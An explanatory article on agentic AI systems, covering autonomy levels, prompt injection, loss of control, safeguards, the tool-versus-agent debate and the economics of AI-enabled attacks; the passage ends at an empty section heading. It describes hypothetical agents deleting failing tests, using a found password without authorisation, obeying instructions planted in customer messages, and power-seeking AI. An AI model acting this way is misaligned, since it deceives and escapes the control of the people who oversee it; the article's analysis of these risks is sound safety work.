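# Agentic AI systems: their economic value and the risk of misuse and loss of control

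## What an AI agent is, and how it can do harm

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions through software or other tools, with little supervision. Since the 2010s, people who write about AI have argued that companies will build agents because a system that finishes a job saves more labour, and so is worth more money, than one that gives advice about it. They have also argued that the abilities that make an agent useful increase the harm it does when someone misuses it or it escapes control.

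An AI system that only answers, predicts or advises, and leaves every action to a person, is called Tool AI. Suppose an online shop charges some of its customers twice. An engineer describes the fault to a chatbot and pastes in the code that handles payments. The chatbot answers that the program probably sends the charge again when the bank is slow to reply, and it proposes changes to four lines. The engineer then judges whether the diagnosis is plausible, changes the file, runs the tests, returns to the chatbot with the error message when one fails, and finally puts the corrected program on the live site.

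With an agent, the engineer writes one sentence asking it to find out why customers are charged twice and to fix the fault. The agent may finish the job while the engineer is at lunch. It opens the payment records, searches the code for the step that charges customers, writes a small test that reproduces the fault, edits the program and runs all the tests. One test fails, so the agent reads the error message, changes its edit and runs the tests again. If it has access, it then installs the repaired program on the site.

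The two systems can use the same language model. A language model takes in text and produces text, and it cannot open a file by itself. In an agent, ordinary software runs the model in a loop. The software gives the model the goal and a description of the situation, and the model produces a message that names an action, such as running the tests. The software carries out that action through a tool and adds the result to the model's input, where it can affect the next action. The loop continues until the model produces a message saying the task is finished or the software reaches a limit on time or cost.

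Long tasks are feasible only because the agent reads the result of each action. If each step of a hundred-step task had a 99% chance of success and no error could be repaired, the whole task would succeed only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). An agent that reads a failed test can try again. Because its next action depends on what it reads, nobody can write down in advance the exact sequence of actions it will take.

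*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes tools as functions that the agent can call to fetch or send information. Examples include a web browser, a program that runs code and a payment service. Memory is a store of what the agent has done and found, which the software can feed back into the model's input during a long job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, calls the tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding". Permissions determine which tools the agent may use, and on what. The repair agent has to read the payment code and change a test copy of the site, but it does not need customers' card numbers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its current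 task requires and requiring fresh authorisation for anything more.

### Degrees of autonomy

There is no agreed line between AI agents and other software. Lassiter and Bent found no standard definition in the research literature, and leading companies also describe agents differently. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, stresses that an agent accomplishes tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. It is more useful to ask how agentic a system is, and in what ways, than whether it is an agent. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) name four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic, especially in combination. Each characteristic is useful but also leaves people able to see less of what the system does.

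Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal when nobody has specified how. An engineer who asks an agent to stop double charges may not know where the fault lies, so an agent that needed to know beforehand would be of little help. Freedom over the method can also lead to better methods than a person would have found. Chan and colleagues cite the puzzling 37th move that AlphaGo used to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. But the person who sets the goal may not see the method the agent uses. An agent told to stop the double charges might stop some charges altogether, and one told to make every test pass might delete the test that fails.

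Directness of impact is the degree to which a system's actions take effect without a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve an action or check the work first. Removing that person saves time, so the shop's agent can repair the site at three in the morning, but it also removes a chance to catch mistakes. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user outside Japan who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. A chatbot with the same misunderstanding would only have made a silly suggestion.

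A goal-directed system acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. This keeps an agent working after the first failed test and gives its owner a number to judge the outcome by. But anything the number leaves out has no weight in the agent's choice of actions. Chan and colleagues give the example of systems that select what people see on social media. A system trained to raise engagement over a long period has an incentive to change users' preferences and beliefs if that makes them engage more. It could do this without anyone having asked for it, and the engagement figures would not reveal it.

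Long-term planning means that a system's decisions depend on one another over time, or that it makes predictions far ahead. An agent needs it for large jobs, such as replacing the shop's whole payment system, which involves moving records, running the old and new programs side by side, and switching over once their results match. But a supervisor who looks in at the fortieth step and sees a customer database being copied can't tell whether this is a sensible precaution or the start of a theft without checking the plan and the thirty-nine earlier steps.

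The same paper distinguishes agency from autonomy with the example of a factory robot, which can work for long stretches without an operator but affects only the product in front of it. An agent's autonomy is how much it does between human decisions, and the danger also depends on what it can affect. Chan and colleagues nevertheless expect companies to keep building systems with more of all four characteristics, because a system that needs less human intervention can do its work more cheaply.

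Autonomy need not rise with ability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a choice that the designer makes. They imagine one agent with a fixed model, fixed tools and a fixed request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and they vary only the role of the user:

- An operator plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms or completes lines of code.
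- A collaborator edits the agent's plan, does some of the tasks and can take over the rest at any time.
- A consultant leaves planning and execution to the agent and supplies preferences and feedback.
- An approver hears from the agent only when a step falls under a risk specified in advance.
- An observer can monitor the work and do little more.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts these five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

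The levels describe how a system is designed to be used, but people may use it differently in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists two weaknesses of keeping a human in the loop: people decide slowly, and they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without enough scrutiny. For example, an engineer whose role is to approve an agent's requests is in effect only an observer if they approve every request without reading it.

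### Three routes to harm

Misuse occurs when a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm. An agent that can find a flaw in payment software can also find it for a thief. Criminals and state-backed attackers have already benefited from agents that follow their instructions. Autonomy can increase the scale of the damage. Shavit and colleagues list among the benefits of agents that a single user can take many more actions than before, such as a radiologist who has time for more patients. The same benefit lets a fraudster target more victims.

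A stranger can also take over an honest user's agent. The shop's agent receives customers' complaints as text, just as it receives the engineer's instruction, so someone who plants instructions in a message, a web page or a database may get the agent to follow them against its user's wishes. Security researchers call this prompt injection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is particularly difficult to defend against because the instructions arrive in outside content that neither the user nor the developer controls. The attacker may not need to steal a password, because the agent already has access, and the damage can include anything the agent's permissions allow.

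Loss of control is harm or unauthorised action by an AI system that nobody with authority over it intended or could stop in time. Suppose the shop's agent has no access to the live site, finds a colleague's password in a file, and uses it to finish the repair. The engineer wanted the repair but never authorised the use of the password. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for far graver scenarios, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, but the causes it describes also apply to smaller cases. The goal a person states may poorly represent what they want. An agent may also learn the wrong goal in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

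An agent that tends to act wrongly does little damage if it has no access to anything important. The same report therefore looks at the agent's environment: how critical the systems it works with are, which channels it can use to affect the world, and what its permissions allow.

Shavit and colleagues draw nearly the same distinctions, which they call abuse, vulnerability and failure, although their "failure" also covers an agent that does its job badly. A real case can fall into more than one category. When an intruder hijacks an agent, the intruder is misusing it and its owner has lost control of it. A criminal's agent may attack more targets than the criminal chose, so the criminal intended only part of the harm. Someone may order an agent to evade supervision, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control over AI, and an agent that then escapes control is following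 its orders. Vague instructions blur the categories in more ordinary cases. If a manager tells an agent to cut the shop's losses by any means, and the agent begins to refuse refunds that the law requires, the fault may lie in the manager's words, the model's interpretation of them, or both.

The cheesecake case shows how many parties can share responsibility for a harm. Shavit and colleagues distinguish between the developer, who trains the model, the deployer, who builds a product around it, and the user, who sets the goal. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept the power to buy, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Because each can blame the others, Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent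 causes. The agent itself cannot fill that role, and Chan and colleagues likewise insist that calling a system an agent does not shift moral responsibility from people to the system.

### Safeguards, and where the model runs

Developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests and by adding separate filters that check what goes into the model and what comes out. None of these safeguards works every time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Developers therefore layer several safeguards, an approach called defence in depth. Harmful requests can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary technical work. A shop's engineer and a thief might send the same request to find weaknesses in a payment program, and a filter strict enough to stop the thief may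 also block the engineer.

Refusals and filters of this kind offer little protection when the request is harmless but the agent goes beyond it. Protection against this comes from narrow permissions, compulsory approval before irreversible steps, and sandboxes, which are closed environments that keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside. Casper and colleagues report Anthropic's argument that a sandbox has to close off both sensitive files and the network, because an agent under hostile control could otherwise use whichever was left open to get around the restriction on the other. These measures make an agent somewhat less useful. For example, an agent in a sealed copy of the shop's site can repair the copy, but a person still has to move the repair to the real site.

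Whether anyone can enforce safeguards depends on where the model runs. A model consists largely of its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls or rents, and users send requests to them through an app or their own software. The developer can filter requests, watch for patterns of abuse, close accounts, fix a flaw for all users at once, or withdraw the model.

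An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A hospital can run it without sending patients' data to another company, researchers can examine it for flaws, and people with small budgets can adapt it to a language that the large developers neglect. But whoever runs the model also decides whether to use any filters, and further training can stop it from refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot see how people use the copies or recall them. If an agent built on a hosted model gets out of control, the developer can cut off access to the model, but only someone who controls the machine can stop an agent running on downloaded weights.

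Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never acquires the knowledge, and this safeguard survives the release of the model's weights better than any other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that it can be ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. That loss would be large for an ability such as finding faults in software, because the harmful and useful skills are largely the same. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced closed models, depending on the ability. If that gap holds, a developer that offers a new ability only through a hosted model with safeguards delays its spread by about a year at most.

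## The case that useful AI would become autonomous, 2011–2022

About ten years before language models made general-purpose agents practical, people were already arguing about whether advanced AI would have to act on its own. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who co-directed the charity evaluator GiveWell, was considering whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, whose staff worked on how to give safe goals to a machine far more intelligent than people. Karnofsky wasn't convinced that such a machine would need goals at all. He raised this doubt with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, in a phone call and about six weeks of emails.

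Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) mostly discussed an imagined system that Karnofsky compared to Google Maps. When a driver enters a destination, Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, ask for another or ignore it. Karnofsky sketched the general version in a few lines of code. It would work out what the user wanted, predict the outcome of each possible action from a fixed set of data and, in the last line, report the action with the best outcome.

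Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, distinguished tools from agents by what each does after calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool presents the calculation to a person, with the likely results of the recommended action and some good alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate calculation from execution in most or all modern software, and so leave out the execution. For example, Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers but could just as easily have displayed a ranked list of possible answers.

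Karnofsky concluded that a tool ought to be "our default picture of how AGI will work". AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a machine vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. He argued that such a tool would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent, because people could inspect its reasoning and test a goal before giving that goal to anything that acts. He did not rule out autonomy permanently. He suggested that people could let a tool collect more of its own data over time, and drop particular steps of human review once experience showed that the tool handled them properly. A company does much the same when it stops approving a coding agent's routine edits after a few months without problems.

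Tallinn mainly objected that such a tool would be unstable, because someone could add a short "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the best action and carried out the answer. Karnofsky agreed that this would probably be easy, but he doubted that sensible people would want to do it. He wrote that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", although Google had announced a self-driving car project seven months earlier.

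Tallinn also asked whether groups with rival systems would be under enormous pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for people. Karnofsky said yes, but he didn't think it mattered much, because a reckless owner could use the tool's advice to develop superweapons and take control of the world without ever letting the tool act, and the first such owner would probably win. Keeping AI a tool does not prevent this kind of misuse. In 2012 he added that if people were likely to launch unsafe agents in a race for power, the remedy was security measures to stop them.

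### The person as the bottleneck

The fullest reply to Karnofsky is Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay from 2016 that its author has revised since. Gwern makes an economic argument and an argument about intelligence. The economic one starts from the waiting time that Tallinn had mentioned, and uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If the part that gets faster took a share p of the original time, and it becomes s times faster, then

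speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The term 1 − p is the time taken by everything that stays the same. The speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes.

Suppose an AI takes an hour to write and test a repair to an online shop's payment program, and an engineer takes another hour to check it, so p is 0.5. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job takes 66 minutes instead of two hours, and the speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. Even with an infinitely fast AI, the engineer would still need an hour, so the speed-up can't exceed 2. Gwern gives the same limit for a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision.

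| Speed of the AI | Time with the check | Time without it | Gain from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 2 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 66 minutes | 6 minutes | 11 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 60.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 101 times faster |

In this example, dropping the check makes the job s + 1 times faster, so the gain from removing the engineer grows as the AI improves. Gwern infers that owners may eventually replace the person with an AI even if it is worse in many other respects.

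The law describes how long one job takes. A firm that cares only about how many repairs it finishes in a week can hire more engineers to check them in parallel, which raises its wage bill but avoids slowing its output. The law also leaves out the value of the check. Suppose an engineer's hour costs £100 and catches every fault, and one repair in fifty has a fault that would cost the firm £10,000. The check then prevents £200 in losses on average, so the firm should keep it. If only one repair in five hundred has such a fault, the check prevents £20 in losses and the firm should drop it. Competition therefore removes people fastest where delay is expensive and errors are rare or cheap for the firm, which has no reason to count losses that fall on others.

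A person working with a program sometimes adds more errors than they catch. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to spot blunders. Later, players left most of the game to the program and picked among its suggestions. According to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided the games from about 2007, some as trivial as a mouse slip. It is easy to tell when the human partner has become a hindrance in chess because the game has a clear winner, but offices and hospitals rarely have such a clear measure.

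Gwern argues that people only wanted advice as a substitute for results. A driver, for example, wants to reach the destination, and knowing the best route is a means to that. He grants that law, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once may slow or stop adoption of agents, but he insists that "the pressure will always be there".

One of his commercial examples is YouTube, which had chosen recommendations by predicting which video a viewer would watch next. It then adopted reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow, so that recommendations took account of their later effects. In 2019 the method's lead author called this YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". Chan and colleagues' warning about social media applies to this kind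 of recommender.

Gwern even doubts that Google Maps is a tool. He assumes that Google constantly tests changes on its users and keeps those that increase use. Drivers who follow the directions alter the traffic, and data about that traffic flows back to Google. He calls the result a "secret agent". A driver still makes every turn, so Google Maps remains Tool AI in the strict sense. But Karnofsky's distinction depends on people considering the advice, so it gives little protection if most drivers follow the route without thinking.

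### Whether acting makes an AI more intelligent

Gwern makes a more ambitious argument about intelligence, claiming that an AI able to choose actions will also give better answers because it can choose what to learn from and what to spend its effort on.

A program that chooses its own tests can need far fewer of them. Suppose it must find the cut-off between safe and unsafe doses of a drug on a scale from 0 to 1, and each test shows only whether one dose is safe. If it tests doses at random, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests to place the cut-off to within 0.001. If it can choose each dose, it tests the middle of the remaining range, so every result halves that range and about ten tests are enough, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. For toy problems of this kind, Gwern cites the general result that choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order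 of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

He finds similar gains throughout the design of AI systems. A network can choose which parts of its input to focus on and how long to work on a hard question. Other programs can choose its training examples or design the network. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo to predict the moves in human games of Go. AlphaGo then played against itself, reached positions that appeared in none of those games, and improved from professional to superhuman strength.

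These examples support the case for autonomy less than they seem to. A network that picks out the important words in a sentence affects nothing outside the computer. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, relies on this kind of selection, and developers can train it by prediction alone. Even a system that learned by acting doesn't have to act when people use it. AlphaGo, for example, can simply recommend moves to a human player. The argument is stronger when an AI can only learn by experimenting in the world. Gwern gives the example of a robot arm, which has to try grips to learn which ones hold, because a set of random arm movements would probably include no successful grip.

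Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents can always match or beat tools. An agent can choose to only communicate, and then it behaves as a tool. An agent's options therefore include all of a tool's options, so the best result it can achieve is at least as valuable as the best a tool can achieve.

This is correct for the best possible agent, but training may not produce that agent. Gwern himself says the agent needs enough data to learn not to act where acting doesn't help, and must look far enough ahead for its experiments to be worthwhile. Suppose acting directly is worth £10 more than giving advice in 5 cases out of 100, and £20 less in the other 95. An agent that acts only in the right five gains £50. If it also acts in three of the wrong ones, it loses £60 on them, and its owner would have done better with a tool. The value V must also include everything that matters,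 because an agent that scores higher only because V leaves out some harm may be worse than the tool it replaces.

He also conceded that reinforcement learning is "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". It is harder to set up and can require far more computation. He expected the results to justify the extra effort and computation as computers improved and tasks became more valuable.

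### Prediction, services and passive software

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares GPT models, the language models behind ChatGPT, to a machine that makes its driver stronger but has no aims of its own. The difficulty of learning from rewards is central to his view. Developers train a GPT model mainly to predict how a text continues. Existing text supplies the correct answer immediately, so the model can learn from trillions of small corrections. An agent that had to act and wait for a reward could never get through so many. Barak estimated that in a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4, the predictor would account for 99.9% of the computation, and a thin layer of further training and instructions would make it an agent.

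Barak accepts most of the economic argument. In the comments under his post, he wrote that he did not claim tools alone could bring the same economic benefits, or that people must always be in the loop. He disagrees with Gwern about where the intelligence comes from. But if the agent-specific part needs only a thousandth of the computation, anyone with a good predictor can turn it into an agent with little extra computation. One reader pointed this out in reply, adding that competition would push companies to do it. Barak's account therefore weakens Gwern's argument about intelligence but strengthens Tallinn's about the short master program. Barak also concluded that, because many agents can use the same predictor, a world of many agents with competing aims is more likely than one that a single AI dominates.

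Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed another alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He imagines a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stopping. Some of the services develop new ones, so the collection can take on almost any task, including AI research. Nobody has to build a single agent with broad and lasting goals. Gwern lists Drexler's report as the opposing view, that narrow tools win economically despite the benefits of agency.

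There is a good commercial case for Drexler's bounded services. A customer usually wants a particular result by a certain date and at a certain price, and gains nothing if the system has goals beyond that. A specialised service is also easier to test, and to replace without rebuilding everything else. Bounded jobs also reduce the human bottleneck. If a person reviews only the finished product, and the review takes 1% of the original time, Amdahl's limit on the speed-up rises from 2 to 100. However, a service that repairs a payment program in fifty steps without asking anyone is still an AI agent, even if it stops when the job is done. Drexler's case against agents with open-ended goals is much stronger than his case against autonomy on a single long task.

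Karnofsky's own evidence was that nearly all software is passive. In 2011 he wrote that it makes predictions and suggestions for people, who let it act only when they are very confident that this is safe. Banks could have automated payment confirmation long ago, but many still ask the customer to confirm, because people like to make the final decision and someone has to be responsible for mistakes.

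Software that acts on its own is easy to overlook because it doesn't need people's input. A car's computer adjusts the fuel mixture many times a second, and trading programs buy and sell faster than a person can read a price. Engineers understand these settings well, so the examples are weak evidence about whether firms would hand over broad tasks full of surprises. The large amount of passive software is also weak evidence, because until recently no program could have handled such tasks, even if its owner had wanted it to.

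### Flammable tables

Companies might build agents even if no customer particularly wants one. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made this point with an analogy in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). If people will pay well for tables and the only wood, or the cheapest, is flammable, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay as much or more for fire-resistant ones.

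Carlsmith is concerned about two dangerous properties, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system with agentic planning uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. A system with strategic awareness has a model good enough to represent what it would gain from power over people. Limiting an AI to giving advice would not rule out agentic planning, because a system that only answers questions could still plan, for example, which information to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

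Carlsmith gives three reasons to expect AI systems that plan. First, planning is useful. People who run a company or a series of experiments spend much of their time choosing actions for the results they expect. Second, the most efficient way to get an AI that learns new tasks from a few examples might be to train a planner in many different environments and then adapt it. Third, planning may emerge unnoticed in a system that developers optimised for something else, such as predicting text. Carlsmith puts most weight on usefulness. If planners had no special advantage at the tasks people care about, he would find that "a substantial source of comfort".

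He also has substantial doubts. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning, specialised systems may need less of it, and fear of the risks may lead developers to build something else. He thinks people have often been wrong when they argued that an AI would need some ability for a task because humans use it. By 2021, systems like GPT-3 could write code without clearly planning, and self-driving cars got by with little understanding of their surroundings, although one might have expected complex code to require high-level planning and driving to require a broad understanding of the environment.

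Carlsmith observes that many of Drexler's arguments address self-improving or unbounded agents, which Carlsmith's own case doesn't depend on. He also shows how limited services could add up to a planner. To automate the strategic work of a chief executive, a company could use one system to propose plans, another to predict their effect on earnings, a third to predict whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth to divide the chosen plan into tasks. Together, the four would form a system that pursues higher earnings, even though none of them has that goal on its own.

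A person could do one of these jobs, such as judging whether a plan is ethical, and Carlsmith thinks this might be a useful check. But as the other parts get faster, the person delays the whole system more, and he considers it plausible that companies will automate more and more of the system. He cites Drexler as disagreeing. Measuring how much of the total time human review takes and how many serious errors it catches can settle part of their disagreement.

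In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Both figures combine six premises, and only one is about the incentive to build such systems, so we can't tell from the increase whether he had become more confident about that incentive.

### Prediction first, reinforcement afterwards

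When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the most capable general-purpose AI continued text and took no action in the world. This was close to Karnofsky's default picture, and it fits Barak's account of where intelligence comes from. It counts against Gwern's claim that tools would be less intelligent than agents, at least for that period. Gwern had also regarded the idea that agent-like behaviour could arise inside a tool as mostly theoretical, but he changed his mind after seeing how well GPT-3, which was trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

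OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, asking people to rate its models' answers and training the models to earn better ratings. Gwern notes that good ratings were hard to get because raters easily fell for fluent but wrong answers. This is also a problem for Tool AI, whose safety depends on people being able to judge what it tells them.

In 2024 OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering, and its results in mathematics and science improved. This supports Gwern's claim that trial and reward can make an AI better at answering questions, although o1 still mostly did only that. In 2025 the company used reinforcement learning on real programming tasks to train the model behind its coding agent, Codex, which is much closer to what Gwern had predicted. Developers have devoted a growing share of computation to this kind of training, so Barak's figure of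 99.9% no longer holds for the newest models, though their training still begins with prediction.

Calculation and execution are still as separable as Karnofsky said, because a language model can only output a description of an action and needs other software to carry it out. But that software is simple, and anyone who can run the model can write it, as Tallinn pointed out in 2011.

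## The case that capable AI strengthens whoever holds it, 2018–2025

An agent that saves labour for an honest company can also save it for a criminal. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) made this argument before general-purpose agents existed. The report grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford. Its 26 authors, who included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later among the founders of Anthropic, considered only technology that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years. They expected AI to take over parts of an attack that had needed "human labor, intelligence and expertise". More people could then carry out a given attack, each could do it more often, and more victims would be worth attacking.

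### Skill, labour and accomplices

Their main example is spear phishing, in which a fraudster poses as someone the victim knows. The fraudster has to find a victim worth deceiving, learn who their friends and colleagues are, and write a message that one of them might have sent. This takes skill and hours of work for each victim. Cruder fraudsters send the same message to millions of people and profit from the few who fall for it. With an AI system that does the research and the writing, a fraudster can send tailored messages to millions of people, and might not need to speak their language.

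An agent can supply skill that its user lacks, and many copies of it can supply labour. It can also replace accomplices, any of whom might lose their nerve, boast or go to the police. If each of five recruits independently had a 20% chance of giving a plot away, it would stay secret only about a third of the time (0.8 to the power of 5). An agent can do a recruit's work without that risk, unless its training makes it refuse or its developer notices the requests.

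The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), explains how much may depend on destructive weapons being hard to make. A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Many cities would then be destroyed, because among billions of people a few would want to do this, out of hatred, for ransom, through delusion or just to see what would happen. He calls people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual".

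He then imagines that the bomb is harder to build, so that five semi-skilled people need a year to produce a single bulky device. Most cities would probably survive. But if the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after one release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few more years. A weapon that does more damage per use can therefore endanger the world even if it is harder to make.

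Bostrom, writing about technology in general, hypothesised that it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless states acquire far greater powers of policing and global governance. He left open whether this is true, but thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Agents matter to the argument because they might reduce the team of five to one. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, expect that with AI one motivated person could do what used to take teams of experts and a lot of money.

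The argument is strongest for attacks that take place entirely on computers, where an agent can do the work itself. An agent can't supply enriched uranium, and someone who follows its instructions in a laboratory still needs equipment and practical skill.

Brundage and colleagues also thought AI might make people more willing to attack. Military drone operators see their targets only on a screen, yet they frequently develop post-traumatic stress. An attacker whose agent chooses and deceives the victims does not have to see them at all, and may also be harder to trace. This is a plausible guess about psychology, but nobody can say how many more attackers it would produce.

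In one scenario in the 2018 report, an AI system works out from a woman's online profile that an advert for model trains will tempt her. A hired freelancer then writes the malicious program, and somebody else buys her stolen password. AI does only one of the jobs in this attack. In June 2026 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, where four of the 2018 authors had worked, published a new report on the same subject. According to Anadolu Agency, it describes models that write and correct code, use digital tools and plan multi-step work, so a single system can do several of those jobs. The Cambridge researchers considered cybercrime perhaps the most immediate danger. They also warned that people have fewer chances to intervene when an agent carries out a long sequence of actions, whether it is misbehaving or being misused.

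### Counting attacks

A simple formula shows how these changes combine:

expected successful attacks = capable actors × attempts by each × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose 100 people are able and willing to carry out some attack, each tries once a year, and 5% of attempts succeed. Now suppose agents give 2,000 people the ability and let each try ten times.

| | Actors | Attempts each | Chance of success | Expected successes |
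|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 1 | 5% | 5 |
| With agents | 2,000 | 10 | 5% | 1,000 |
| With agents and better defences | 2,000 | 10 | 0.025% | 5 |

There are 20 times as many attackers and each makes 10 times as many attempts, so there are 200 times as many successes. To get back to five a year, defenders would have to make each attempt 200 times less likely to succeed.

The newcomers would probably be worse at it than the original 100. If only 1% of their attempts succeeded, the total would be 240 instead of 1,000, still 48 times the old figure. The formula also leaves out that many attempts may rely on the same weakness, in which case a single repair could stop thousands of them at once.

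A capable agent can also increase the damage from each success. If the damage stays at £100,000 per success, the yearly loss rises from £500,000 to £100 million. If the agent helps the attacker take ten times as much from each victim, the loss is £1 billion, and defenders would have to cut the success rate to 0.0025% to bring it back to £500,000.

For an attack like Bostrom's pathogen, the average number of successes matters less than the chance of at least one. If 20 groups each had a 5% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require cutting each group's chance to about 0.05%.

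Past attacks give little support for putting very large numbers into the damage term. A July 2026 report from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, examined whether AI could enable a catastrophic cyberattack on the American power grid. Such an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week, which is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. Agents could make ordinary attacks far more common without bringing anyone close to an attack on that scale. It is also uncertain whether the use of AI by criminals and states has made cyberattacks larger or more severe overall, according to Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review*.

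### When defenders have agents too

The calculation assumes the chance of success stays at 5% until defenders improve, but defenders can use the same agents to find and repair weaknesses first. Brundage and colleagues discussed which side would gain more in the long run but reached no firm conclusion.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study how the balance between attack and defence changes when both sides invest more. They write the expected success of an attack as F(A, D), where A is the attacker's investment and D the defender's. They measure the balance by dividing D by the smallest A that gives the attacker a chosen degree of success, so a higher ratio means an easier attack. The ratio can change as D grows, and if it rises, growth in investment favours the attacker. Some earlier writers had treated the ratio as fixed, which would mean that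 if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defence, $6 million must just overcome $2 million.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws, growth in both sides' resources favours the attacker at first and the defender later. They compare this to a wall along a border. Half a wall gives little protection because the attacker can go round it, so a whole wall gives much more than twice as much. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its fortifications on the German border, along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe find it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

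A small example shows how the same pattern can arise in software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side's agents find any given flaw with probability q, independently of the other side, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. On average, the number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses is

100 × q × (1 − q)

This is 9 when q is 10%, rises to 25 when q is 50%, falls back to 9 at 90%, and is about 1 at 99%. Better agents therefore help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and after that they help the defender. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and even at 99% there is about a 63% chance that at least one remains. The defender has to find nearly every flaw, and keep doing so as programmers add new code.

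Defenders of software can come close to keeping up with attackers, because a developer writes a repair once and can send it to every connected machine within days. Protecting people from a disease takes longer. Scientists have to develop a vaccine or drug and test it on volunteers, then factories have to produce millions of doses, which nurses give to one person at a time. The first fully tested covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Amdahl's law applies here too: better AI could shorten the design stage, but trials and manufacturing would still take months, so a defender with the better AI could still lose.

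Repairs also don't help people who never install them. In another scenario from the 2018 report, large companies use AI to find and fix flaws, and criminals adopt the same methods a year or two later to attack devices. Fully updated computers mostly resist, but older phones and household devices don't, and the criminals extort €300 from each of tens of millions of people.

### How abilities spread

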